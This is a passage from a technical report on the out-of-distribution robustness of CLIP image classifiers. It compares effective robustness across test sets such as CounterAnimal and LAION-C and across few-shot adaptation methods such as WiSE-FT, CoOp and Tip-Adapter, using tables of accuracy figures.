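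Shi and colleagues largely agree with Fang and colleagues on the facts, although they present their results as a challenge to the robustness that Fang and colleagues reported. Both groups attribute the advantage to training data. Fang and colleagues count the benefit of better data as robustness, while Shi and colleagues count only what remains after the comparison accounts for the data. Shi and colleagues' definition is better for deciding whether a training method helps a model cope with unfamiliar images.

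The distinction matters less to someone choosing a model. A zero-shot model that classifies sketches well is useful for sketches even if its training data fully explain its accuracy, and Shi and colleagues accept that zero-shot CLIP can reach high OOD accuracy. The second reference matters to this person only if their pictures are unlike anything in the training data, because then a high ρ measured against ImageNet is a poor guide to how well the model will do on them.

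### The few-shot curve with a second reference

Radford and colleagues used ImageNet as the only in-distribution test set for their curve from zero-shot to fully supervised CLIP. That choice affects the height of the curve, but not the direct comparison between the zero-shot classifier and the 16-shot probe, which needs no baseline.

A second reference could still change the explanation for the decline in ρ. Fitting a probe to ImageNet's labels may lower accuracy on web pictures as well as on sketches. The plane would then predict a lower OOD accuracy for the probe than for the zero-shot classifier, and some or all of the decline would disappear. Fitting the probe would have raised accuracy on one in-distribution source, ImageNet, while lowering it on another, the web pictures.

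The two ends of the curve give some support to this idea. With ImageNet as the only reference, the average ρ is 5.96 for zero-shot LAION models and −1.29 after full fine-tuning. With two references, it is 0.00 for the zero-shot models and 2.01 after fine-tuning, so there is no decline. For YFCC models, adding the second reference reduces the decline from 3.6 points to 1.0. The comparison is rough because the averages may not cover the same models before and after fine-tuning.

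Shi and colleagues did not test few-shot classifiers, so their results do not show what happens between the two ends of the curve. Redrawing the whole curve would require a model whose training data is public, such as one of the OpenCLIP models, and its accuracy on web pictures for each number of labels. The original curve came from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) changed the reference in another way, by sorting images according to how strongly they contain cues that usually accompany a category, such as a typical background. Using 89 models, it then predicted each model's accuracy on the images with the weakest cues from its accuracy on those with the strongest. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet on top of CLIP's frozen encoder again significantly reduced CLIP's effective robustness. The decline therefore extends beyond the usual test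 sets, although this study did not use a reference from CLIP's own training data either.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Researchers have also built test sets to be hard for web-trained models. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of the usual test sets target the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They made a set called CounterAnimal to target CLIP's:

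1. Download the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist.
2. Remove photographs with wrong labels, damage, several kinds of animal, or an animal that is small or mostly hidden.
3. Label the background of each remaining photograph by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.
4. Run a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. Keep an animal if the model's accuracy differs by more than 5% between backgrounds. Put the background with the highest accuracy in the "easy" group and the one with the lowest in the "hard" group.

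The finished set covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used to choose them recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

Accuracy generally fell less between the easy and hard photographs for ImageNet models than for CLIP models, so Wang and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to the misleading cues in CounterAnimal. They then repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the groups, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table shows accuracy on the easy and hard photographs in both sets.

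| Model | CounterAnimal, easy → hard | Drop | CounterAnimal-I, easy → hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (chose CounterAnimal) | 67.1% → 37.0% | 30.2 | 57.3% → 37.6% | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% → 70.3% | 15.1 | 81.7% → 67.6% | 14.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (chose CounterAnimal-I) | 81.4% → 66.1% | 15.4 | 80.7% → 53.0% | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% → 75.0% | 10.0 | 85.1% → 66.6% | 18.4 |

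OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate on CounterAnimal's easy photographs, but CLIP is 4.7 points worse on the hard ones. On CounterAnimal-I, CLIP is 3.4 points worse on the easy photographs and 0.9 points better on the hard ones. Which model appears more robust depends on which model was used to select the test photographs, much as with ImageNet-A.

Wang and colleagues see this reversal as confirmation that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different misleading cues. This is plausible, since when they searched LAION-5B for pictures of the animals, the easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. But choosing photographs by one model's mistakes also selects for that model's quirks. Averaging 80 caption templates instead of using one reduced the drop for the model used to choose the photographs from 30.2 to 23.5 points, and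 they acknowledge that their procedure overfitted to the caption.

Several later studies cast doubt on whether backgrounds cause most of the drop. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, cut out the animals and placed them on a plain grey background. This reduced CLIP ViT-L/14's gap between easy and hard photographs from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half remained without the original backgrounds. A version of CLIP that takes the animal's outline as an extra input had a gap of 15.2 points instead of 17.0, but this is weaker evidence because the background stayed visible.

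Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, hid groups of image patches from CLIP's ViT-B/16 to find which regions led to each answer. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but backgrounds accounted for only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors. Most errors confused similar animals, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. These figures imply that background errors explain less than 2 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups, compared with the 6.5 points that disappeared in the cut-out experiment. The lower estimate may miss cases in which the background decides between two similar animals.

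The animals in the hard photographs may simply be harder to see. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) notes that camouflage often makes them difficult even for people to find, while the easy photographs often have a white background. This would explain why every ImageNet model also does worse on the hard photographs.

Backgrounds may still affect CLIP's accuracy. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 different settings, CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, though flaws in the edited images may have contributed. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual cues, but worse when category names were ambiguous or a picture contained text.

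Wang and colleagues also analysed why CLIP's training does not prevent it from learning such cues. In their simplified model, an object belongs to category y = +1 or −1, and the background has a value a that equals y with probability p. The object feature is normally distributed around y with variance σ², and the background feature around m·a with variance s². For a CLIP model with linear encoders, if p is close to 1 and m is at least (σ² + 2)/2, the error on pictures with a misleading background is, up to a small term, at least 1 − Φ(κ), where

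κ = (σ² + 2 − 2mp) / √[ (1 + σ²)²σ² + (2mp − 1)²s² ]

As p approaches 1, the numerator becomes zero or negative, so the error is at least about 50%, no better than guessing. The result shows that CLIP's loss offers no general protection. It does not show that CLIP usually fails this way, because it requires a background signal that is strong and almost always predicts the correct label in training. An experiment with coloured backgrounds was consistent with the result. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss gave no more robustness than ordinary fine-tuning, which fits Fang and colleagues' finding that the loss is not the source of CLIP's advantage.

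The choice of training data made more difference. On CounterAnimal, ViT-L/14 models dropped 17.6 points when trained on LAION-400M, 16.0 when trained on LAION-2B and 9.4 when trained on DataComp-1B, which is more strictly filtered. The DataComp model scored 79.9% on the hard photographs, only 1.6 points lower than an ImageNet model with the same accuracy on the easy ones.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found that model rankings can also change with how often a cue is misleading. They tested models that answer yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture. They did not measure the effective robustness of image classifiers, so their results add no direct evidence about CLIP's zero-shot advantage.

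### Distortions that are rare on the web

Synthetic test sets can also be familiar to web-trained models. The standard ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with similar damage in the web dataset LAION. A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because it has trained on such damage.

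To avoid this, they designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- replacing small tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar colour
- shifting horizontal strips and colour channels, as in a digital glitch
- redrawing the picture as bent vertical lines
- covering it with geometric shapes
- covering it with patches from other images
- brightening and darkening it in a checkerboard pattern

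Each distortion has five strengths. The pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, grouped into 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "boat", with 273 pictures per category. This makes about 131,000 distorted images.

Li and colleagues measured how much the images in LAION-C and ImageNet-C differ from those in LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of image features in two collections. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The features came from a CLIP model, so the distance depends on which differences CLIP's features capture.

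Most of the 58 models tested did much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and the differences between models were larger. A ViT-H trained on LAION-2B and then on ImageNet labels scored 99.8% on the undistorted pictures but averaged 57% over the six distortions. After fine-tuning on ImageNet training pictures with the same distortions, it averaged 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures barely changed. Such a large gain from familiarity with the distortions supports the suspicion about older test sets.

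The best models nevertheless coped well with distortions they had probably never trained on. Li and colleagues showed the images to 19 people in a laboratory, each image for 2.5 seconds. The best model was far more accurate than the best person on the shapes, patches and checkerboards, and about equal on the other three distortions, though people did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. So these models' robustness cannot come entirely from having trained on the test distortions.

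LAION-C does not show how much of that robustness zero-shot classifiers have. Most of the web-trained models in the study had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, and Li and colleagues compared accuracies without calculating ρ. Testing zero-shot and few-shot classifiers with the same encoder on these images would show whether using ImageNet labels also reduces accuracy on distortions that are new to the model.

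## Can a model learn from a few labels and stay robust?

A linear probe discards the category names, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in the encoder. Several other methods learn from labels while keeping more of the zero-shot model. With 16 labelled images per class, the best of these methods are more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet and on average across shifted test sets. Their effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2 still falls, because their accuracy there rises by less than the baseline predicts from their ImageNet gain.

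| Method | What it changes | What it keeps of the zero-shot model |
|---|---|---|
| WiSE-FT | All weights | A share of every original weight |
| LP-FT | The last layer, then all weights | Most of the image features |
| FLYP | Both encoders | The category names and CLIP's loss |
| CoOp, CoCoOp | The words around the category name | Both encoders and the category names |
| Tip-Adapter | Nothing, but it adds scores from stored examples | The whole zero-shot classifier |

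### Averaging weights from before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues developed WiSE-FT, which has two steps:

1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model in the ordinary way, with the text-based classifier as the initial last layer.
2. Average every weight with its value before fine-tuning, θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

θ₀ are the zero-shot weights, θ₁ are the fine-tuned weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it runs as fast as the original. The table gives results for the largest CLIP model after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet's labels, with ρ calculated from the ImageNetV2 baseline used throughout this report.

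| α | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 70.5% | 60.9% | 68.5% | 77.6% | 89.0% | +5.8 |
| 0.25 | 84.2% | 77.5% | 64.6% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 90.3% | +3.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% | 89.4% | +1.8 |
| 0.75 | 87.0% | 78.8% | 62.5% | 68.1% | 75.2% | 86.1% | +0.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 76.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% | 79.8% | −0.1 |

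With α = 0.5, the averaged model beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on all six test sets. Its average accuracy on the five shifted sets is 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. Yet its ρ is 4 points lower than the zero-shot model's. ImageNet accuracy rose by 10.2 points. The baseline predicts that this would raise ImageNetV2 accuracy by 13.0 points, but it rose by 9.0. The highest possible ρ also falls as ImageNet accuracy rises, but only from 11.9 to 9.1 points, so this explains only part of the decline.

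Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 as a default, though it can reduce ImageNet accuracy. For ALIGN, a Google model similar to CLIP, this setting raised average accuracy on the shifted datasets by 3.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points.

The benefit of averaging weights is easiest to see when only the last layer has changed, because averaging two linear classifiers' weights is then the same as averaging their scores. Suppose the zero-shot classifier gives a drawing of a lemon a score of 5 for "lemon" and 1 for "orange", while the trained one gives it 2 and 3. The average scores are 3.5 for "lemon" and 2 for "orange", so the averaged classifier correctly chooses "lemon", the answer of the more confident classifier.

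This works if each classifier is more confident on the kind of picture it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between a classifier's two highest scores. The zero-shot classifier was more confident on shifted pictures and the trained one on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the zero-shot classifier's answer prevailed more often than the trained classifier's on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

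Averaging the weights of two networks usually fails because a network's output is not linear in its weights. If the two networks were trained from different random starting weights, their average does no better than guessing. WiSE-FT avoids this problem because the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one and stayed close enough that accuracy remains high along the straight line between their weights. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, the averaged network was at least as accurate as picking one of the two models at random for each image, with probability α of picking the fine-tuned one.

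This condition can fail with a different fine-tuning method. For the method in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), α = 0.5 was not close to the best choice, possibly because training moves the weights out of the region where averaging works.

Weight averaging also requires a working classifier at α = 0, which self-supervised models lack. In their low-shot tests, Singh and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of a linear-probed version of such a model with those of a version they had fine-tuned further.

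With few labels, the best α depends on how many there are. Wortsman and colleagues averaged zero-shot classifiers with probes trained on 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 images per class from seven datasets, including ImageNet. With one image per class, the zero-shot classifier beat the probe and a small α worked best. With more images, a larger α was better. They measured only in-distribution (ID) accuracy in this experiment, not robustness. *AWE*, by Gagnon-Audet, Schwab and Monti, adapts weight averaging to few-shot fine-tuning, where there is far too little data to constrain a model with so much capacity.

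### Fitting the last layer first

In Kumar and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning distorts features because the last layer starts out wrong. LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) therefore fits a linear probe on the frozen encoder first, then fine-tunes the whole network with that probe as the initial last layer.

In the small network from the earlier example of feature distortion, ordinary fine-tuning led to an output of 0.786 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). The pre-trained feature was already correct, so first using a probe to set the last layer's weight to 1 leaves no error on the training examples. Fine-tuning updates are proportional to that error, so the feature does not change and the output for (0, 1) is correct.

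Real features are imperfect, so the probe still makes mistakes and fine-tuning after it still changes the encoder, but usually less than ordinary fine-tuning does. Across the ten distribution shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested, LP-FT was on average about 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning in-distribution and 10 points better out-of-distribution (OOD).

CLIP's text encoder provides a reasonable last layer without a probe. Wortsman and colleagues started from this layer when they fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16, and accuracy still fell by 13.1 points on ImageNet-A and 12.0 on ImageNet-R. The drop was roughly twice as large when Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the same image encoder in the ordinary way. This suggests that a good last layer prevents only some of the damage, although other training settings may also have differed.

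LP-FT is also less attractive when labels are scarce, because its first step is to train a linear probe on those few labels. With one image per class, a linear probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 gets only 22% accuracy on ImageNet, so fine-tuning would again start from a poor last layer.

### Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss

FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", turns each label into a caption such as "A photo of a goldfish." and continues CLIP's original training on the image-caption pairs, updating both encoders. Afterwards, the text encoder builds the classifier from the category names as before, so FLYP adds no separate last layer. Unlike in pre-training, a batch can contain two goldfish pictures with identical captions, and the loss then treats each picture's caption as wrong for the other.

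The evidence for fine-tuning with the image-text loss is mixed. Tu and colleagues found that it preserved CLIP's reliance on shape, which ordinary fine-tuning reduced. But in the CounterAnimal study's experiment with coloured backgrounds, it gave no more robustness than ordinary fine-tuning.

Wortsman and colleagues also tested weight averaging on BASIC-L, a large Google model that its developers had fine-tuned with a contrastive loss on half of ImageNet's training images. Averaging the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights at α = 0.5 raised average accuracy on five shifted sets by more than 7 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points. This fine-tuning had therefore lost a lot of accuracy under shift that averaging could restore.

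### Learning the words around the category name

CoOp, short for context optimization, leaves both encoders frozen and learns a better caption. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors v₁ to v₁₆, which do not have to correspond to real words. The text vector for category k is then

tₖ = text encoder(v₁, v₂, …, v₁₆, name of category k)

Training runs as follows:

1. Build the 1,000 text vectors with the current v₁ to v₁₆.
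2. Classify the labelled images by their similarity to these vectors and compute the cross-entropy loss.
3. Trace the loss back through the frozen text encoder and adjust only v₁ to v₁₆.

CoOp uses the same learned vectors for all categories, so it cannot tune one category's classifier independently of the others. This limits how closely it can fit a few images. Training is also slow. *Cross-Modal Concept Learning and Inference for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that 16-shot training on ImageNet took 14 hours and 40 minutes on one graphics card.

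Even this small change can overfit. *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-Free CLIP-Based Adaptation* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that learn from half of a dataset's categories and then classify the other half. Over 11 datasets, accuracy on the new categories averages 74.2% for zero-shot CLIP and 63.2% for CoOp. CoOp's learned caption suits the training categories but works less well than the plain English caption with other category names.

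CoCoOp, or conditional CoOp, tries to fix this problem by adding a small network that adjusts the learned vectors for each picture, so the caption depends partly on the picture's content. Its accuracy on new categories is 71.7%, closer to zero-shot CLIP's but still below it.

### Adding stored examples to the text classifier

Tip-Adapter needs no training. It encodes all the labelled images once and stores their features fᵢ with their labels. To classify a new picture with features v, it adds a term for similar stored images to the usual text score:

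score of category k = text score + a · Σ exp( −δ(1 − v·fᵢ) )

The sum runs over the stored images of category k. The number a sets how much weight the stored images get, and δ sets how quickly an image's contribution falls as its similarity decreases. With δ = 4.5, a stored image with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.64, and one with a similarity of 0.6 contributes 0.17. Setting a to zero gives the zero-shot classifier.

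A second version, Tip-Adapter-F, trains the stored features as weights. Training took five minutes in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Both versions need memory for every labelled image, so they suit small datasets. When Wang and colleagues tried to store the whole ImageNet training set, they ran out of memory.

In *Rethinking Visual Content Refinement in Low-Shot CLIP Adaptation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) improve the test picture's features instead. They take random crops of several sizes and, for each size, keep the crop with the largest gap between CLIP's two highest class scores. They then average the features of these crops and the whole picture. This raised Tip-Adapter's average accuracy on few-shot classification by about 2 points without further training.

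Wang and colleagues replaced the stored images with the average feature vector μₖ of each category and one covariance matrix Σ for all categories, which describes how features vary within a category. The image-based classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹μₖ, so it relies less on features that vary a lot among images of the same category. They added its scores to those of the text classifier. This method, Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA), took 1.6 seconds on 16-shot ImageNet with a large CLIP model and reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 79.4% for Tip-Adapter-F.

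### The 16-shot transfer test

Papers on few-shot CLIP usually measure robustness by adapting the model to 16 ImageNet images per class, then testing it, without further adaptation, on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. The table below gives Wang and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16, including the average over the four shifted sets. The last column, ρ, is not in their table.

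| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average of the four | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66.7% | 60.8% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 74.0% | 57.2% | +7.0 |
| CoOp | 71.9% | 64.2% | 46.7% | 48.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% | +4.8 |
| Tip-Adapter | 70.5% | 63.3% | 48.7% | 50.6% | 77.7% | 60.1% | +5.5 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 73.7% | 65.7% | 48.5% | 49.4% | 77.2% | 60.2% | +4.4 |
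| GDA | 72.2% | 65.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 77.0% | 60.4% | +5.4 |

All four methods beat the zero-shot classifier on every test set, so their relative robustness (τ) is positive, but their effective robustness (ρ) is lower than the zero-shot classifier's. For example, Tip-Adapter-F gains 4.9 points on ImageNetV2, while the baseline predicts a gain of 7.5 points given its improvement on ImageNet.

CoOp and Tip-Adapter-F still do much better than a 16-shot linear probe, which has a ρ of about 3 on this encoder and loses accuracy on all four shifted sets. Random guessing cannot explain their remaining ρ. If we took an ordinary classifier with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet and replaced some of its answers with random ones, it would have a ρ of only 1.3 when it matched CoOp and 0.8 when it matched Tip-Adapter-F.

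### How much of the gain comes from better captions?

The zero-shot row in this table uses a single caption template. With averaged templates, which also require no labels, Wortsman and colleagues' zero-shot ViT-B/16 gets 68.3% on ImageNet. Its average on the four shifted sets is 59.4%, 2.2 points higher than in the zero-shot row above. Wang and colleagues average templates for GDA on ImageNet, so the averaged-template model is a fairer baseline for their method. The next table shows how many points each 16-shot method gains or loses against that baseline.

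| Method | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | +2.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
| Tip-Adapter | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | +3.8 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| GDA | +3.1 | +0.8 | +0.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 |

Most of the improvement under shift has disappeared. The remaining gain is mainly on ImageNetV2, the test set most like ImageNet. Radford and colleagues found the same pattern for the fully supervised probe. CoOp is now less accurate than the zero-shot classifier on the other three sets.

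The numbers come from two papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Zhang and colleagues list CoOp's average on the shifted sets as 59.3%, 0.9 points higher than Wang and colleagues do, but even the higher figure only equals that of the zero-shot classifier with averaged templates.

WiSE-FT holds up slightly better. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same encoder on 16 images per class, then averaged its weights equally with those of the zero-shot model (α = 0.5). The averaged model scored 72.4% on ImageNet, 49.7% on ImageNet-Sketch and 78.5% on ImageNet-R. It beat their zero-shot classifier by 1.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.9 on ImageNet-R. With all of ImageNet's labels, the same procedure gained 5.7 and 1.1 points. Training on more ImageNet photographs can therefore improve accuracy on drawings, provided the model keeps part of its original weights.

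### Other few-shot methods

Later methods raised ImageNet accuracy further, but not always accuracy under shift. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits DeConfusion with CLIP for Few-Shot Learning*, start from the observation that CLIP mixes up certain categories in a regular way. Their method, LDC, trains small networks to predict this confusion from the picture and the zero-shot scores, and subtracts it:

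corrected scores = zero-shot scores − predicted confusion

A penalty keeps the corrected scores close to the zero-shot ones. LDC also computes separate scores from features at four depths of the image encoder. It combines both sets with a weight that depends on the image.

The table below gives 16-shot results for ViT-B/16 from Li and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues. A dash means the comparison did not include that test set. MaPLe and RPO also learn prompts. Zhang and colleagues' method, CCLI, compares the picture with 1,000 visual concepts such as colours, shapes and materials. TPT uses no labels and adjusts the caption separately for each test picture.

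| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 71.0% | 64.1% | 48.8% | 50.6% | 76.2% | +5.7 |
| MaPLe | 70.7% | 64.1% | 49.2% | – | – | +6.0 |
| RPO | 71.7% | 65.1% | 49.3% | – | – | +6.1 |
| CCLI | 74.6% | 67.2% | 49.8% | 58.0% | 77.8% | +4.8 |
| LDC | 73.9% | 66.1% | 48.9% | – | – | +4.6 |
| TPT, no labels | 69.0% | 63.5% | 47.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% | +7.3 |

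LDC beats RPO by 2.2 points on ImageNet and 1.0 on ImageNetV2, but is 0.4 points worse on ImageNet-Sketch. The contrast is sharper for CLIP's ResNet-50, where LDC improves on the zero-shot classifier by 6.3 points on ImageNet and 4.8 on ImageNetV2, but by only 0.1 on ImageNet-Sketch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sketch result fell short of their expectations and that the method may not suit large shifts. This may be because LDC learns which categories CLIP confuses in photographs. A correction that uses colour and texture to tell two animals apart would help little with black-and-white drawings.

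CCLI has the best accuracy on all five test sets. Its 58.0% on ImageNet-A is unusually high, about 8 points above zero-shot CLIP with averaged templates, but its gain on ImageNet-R is only 0.2 points. These uneven gains look more like a strength on one kind of picture than general robustness.

TPT is a useful reference point because it uses no ImageNet labels. It averages 60.8% on the four shifted sets, slightly more than the best method in Wang and colleagues' table, and it has the highest ρ here. The methods trained on labels mostly do better on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. TPT's drawback is that it must optimise a caption for every picture it classifies.

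### Fewer than 16 images per class

Li et al. and Zhang et al. also report accuracy with 1 to 16 labeled images per class on ImageNet and ten other datasets, but they test on the shifted datasets only with 16 images per class. The table shows their ImageNet results for CLIP's ResNet-50, which gets 60.3% zero-shot.

| Images per class | Linear probe | CoOp | Tip-Adapter-F | LDC | CCLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
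| 1 | 22.2% | 57.2% | 61.3% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 31.9% | 57.8% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 41.2% | 60.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| 8 | 49.5% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 56.1% | 63.0% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 66.5% |

CoOp needs eight images per class to beat the zero-shot classifier, even though it starts with the category names. The methods that add to the zero-shot scores already beat it with one image per class, though LDC does so by only 0.2 points. LDC is the best of the five methods at 16 images per class but only third at one or two, so ranking methods by their 16-shot results can mislead someone with less data.

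Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues initialized an eight-shot probe from text embeddings and trained it with a penalty. It beat zero-shot CLIP on all four shifted test sets. Its ρ on ImageNetV2 is about 5 points, similar to that of the 16-shot methods above.

Whether that is a decline depends on which published zero-shot ImageNet score is used. Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues all list the same four scores on the shifted sets for zero-shot ViT-B/16, but their ImageNet scores are 66.7%, 67.8% and 68.7%, which give this one classifier a ρ of about 7, 6 or 5 points. The ImageNet scores probably differ because some tables combine results from different captions. Eight labels per class lower ρ by 2 points if the zero-shot score is 66.7%, but leave it unchanged if the score is 68.7%. A value of ρ is reliable only if both accuracies come from the same classifier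 with the same captions.

### Which number should a user care about?

For someone choosing a classifier, accuracy on pictures like their own matters most. If those pictures resemble ImageNetV2, Tip-Adapter-F is a better choice than zero-shot CLIP despite its lower ρ, because it classifies more of them correctly. If they are drawings, the Sketch and ImageNet-R columns are more relevant, and there 16 labelled photographs per class improve accuracy little or not at all. CoOp would be less accurate on drawings than averaging caption templates.

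The relevant measure is τ, calculated against the best available zero-shot classifier. A negative τ on images like the user's own is a good reason to reject a method, no matter how much it improves accuracy on ImageNet.

ρ answers a different question, namely how much of an improvement on ImageNet to expect elsewhere. Tip-Adapter-F achieves only about two-thirds of the gain on ImageNetV2 that the baseline predicts. A developer who tracks ImageNet accuracy alone would overestimate the benefit by a similar amount, and by more on sketches. This makes ρ useful for research on adaptation methods, and as a warning when nobody has tested a method on the pictures that matter.

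Many users have a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. If a share s of them is shifted, the expected accuracy is

(1 − s) · ID accuracy + s · OOD accuracy

Tip-Adapter-F is 4.7 points better than TPT on ImageNet and 0.6 points worse on average under shift. Although TPT's ρ is almost 3 points higher, by this formula it is the better choice only if at least 89% of the pictures are shifted.

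## Does the pattern hold beyond ImageNet?

Most results so far concern ImageNet's categories, which are objects and animals that people often photograph and describe online. On images from wildlife cameras and microscopes, zero-shot CLIP is too inaccurate to be of much use, even when it loses little accuracy under a shift. Training it on labelled examples of these images raises its OOD accuracy rather than lowering it, and models pre-trained only on ImageNet can do as well or better.

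### Wildlife cameras and tissue images

WILDS is a collection of datasets from Stanford University with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new camera or a new hospital. Singh and colleagues used two of these datasets alongside ImageNet. iWildCam has photographs of 182 animal species from automatic cameras, and its OOD pictures come from cameras absent from the training data. In Camelyon17, a model must classify 96-by-96-pixel images of lymph node tissue as normal or containing a breast cancer tumour.

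Singh and colleagues trained on three small amounts of data and on the full training sets:

| Dataset | Smallest amount | Middle amount | Largest small amount | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 images | 5,000 | about 13,000 | 1.28 million |
| iWildCam | 1,370 | 12,973 | 25,931 | 129,809 |
| Camelyon17 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 302,436 |

Only the ImageNet training sets are few-shot in the sense used here. Camelyon17 has just two categories, so even its smallest training set has 1,500 images per category. In iWildCam's smallest training set, some species have one image and others have up to 480.

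The next table gives accuracy averaged over the three small amounts of labelled data, except for zero-shot CLIP, which used no labels. In the other rows, Singh and colleagues froze a ViT-B/16 encoder and trained only a new last layer. MSN and DINO are self-supervised methods, pre-trained here on ImageNet images without labels. ImageNet's OOD accuracy is the average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Accuracy on the other two datasets weights every category equally, however rare.

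| Model | ImageNet, ID → OOD | iWildCam, ID → OOD | Camelyon17, ID → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9% → 57.4% | 9.7% → 16.8% | 50.5% → 51.6% |
| CLIP, new last layer | 50.8% → 27.5% | 23.8% → 19.1% | 84.9% → 77.3% |
| MSN | 61.4% → 22.8% | 24.8% → 19.7% | 86.4% → 78.8% |
| DINO | 56.7% → 22.0% | 27.4% → 19.8% | 86.9% → 84.3% |
| Supervised, ImageNet labels | – | 22.3% → 18.6% | 83.4% → 83.2% |
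| Supervised, ImageNet-21K labels | – | 16.8% → 16.9% | 85.2% → 81.1% |

Training a new last layer halves CLIP's OOD accuracy on ImageNet, as the earlier few-shot results would suggest. But it raises OOD accuracy by 26 points on Camelyon17, because zero-shot CLIP is no better than chance at telling tumour from normal tissue. DINO leads on both Camelyon17 test sets and both iWildCam test sets, although its lead over MSN on new cameras in iWildCam is only 0.2 points.

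CLIP's web captions probably contain few descriptions of tissue squares or blurred animals at the edge of night-time photographs. That would fit Udandarao and colleagues' finding that zero-shot accuracy depends on how often a concept occurs in the pre-training data. More pre-training data did not generally help either. The network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K did worse on new cameras and at the new hospital than the one pre-trained on the smaller standard ImageNet.

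No ImageNet-trained encoder was best on every dataset. Among the self-supervised encoders, MSN's ViT-B/16 performed best on ImageNet, a smaller MSN model did better than it on iWildCam images from new cameras, and a smaller DINO model performed best on Camelyon17.

Taori and colleagues had found that networks trained on fewer ImageNet labels stay on the baseline, but their smallest training set had 40 images per class. Singh and colleagues tested smaller sets. They fitted their ImageNet baseline to self-supervised models with about 1, 2, 5 and 13 images per class, plus two models trained on all the labels, and one line fitted them all fairly well (R² = 0.94). This suggests that training on few labels, even about one image per class, does not by itself make a model effectively robust.

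### A high ρ on a poor classifier

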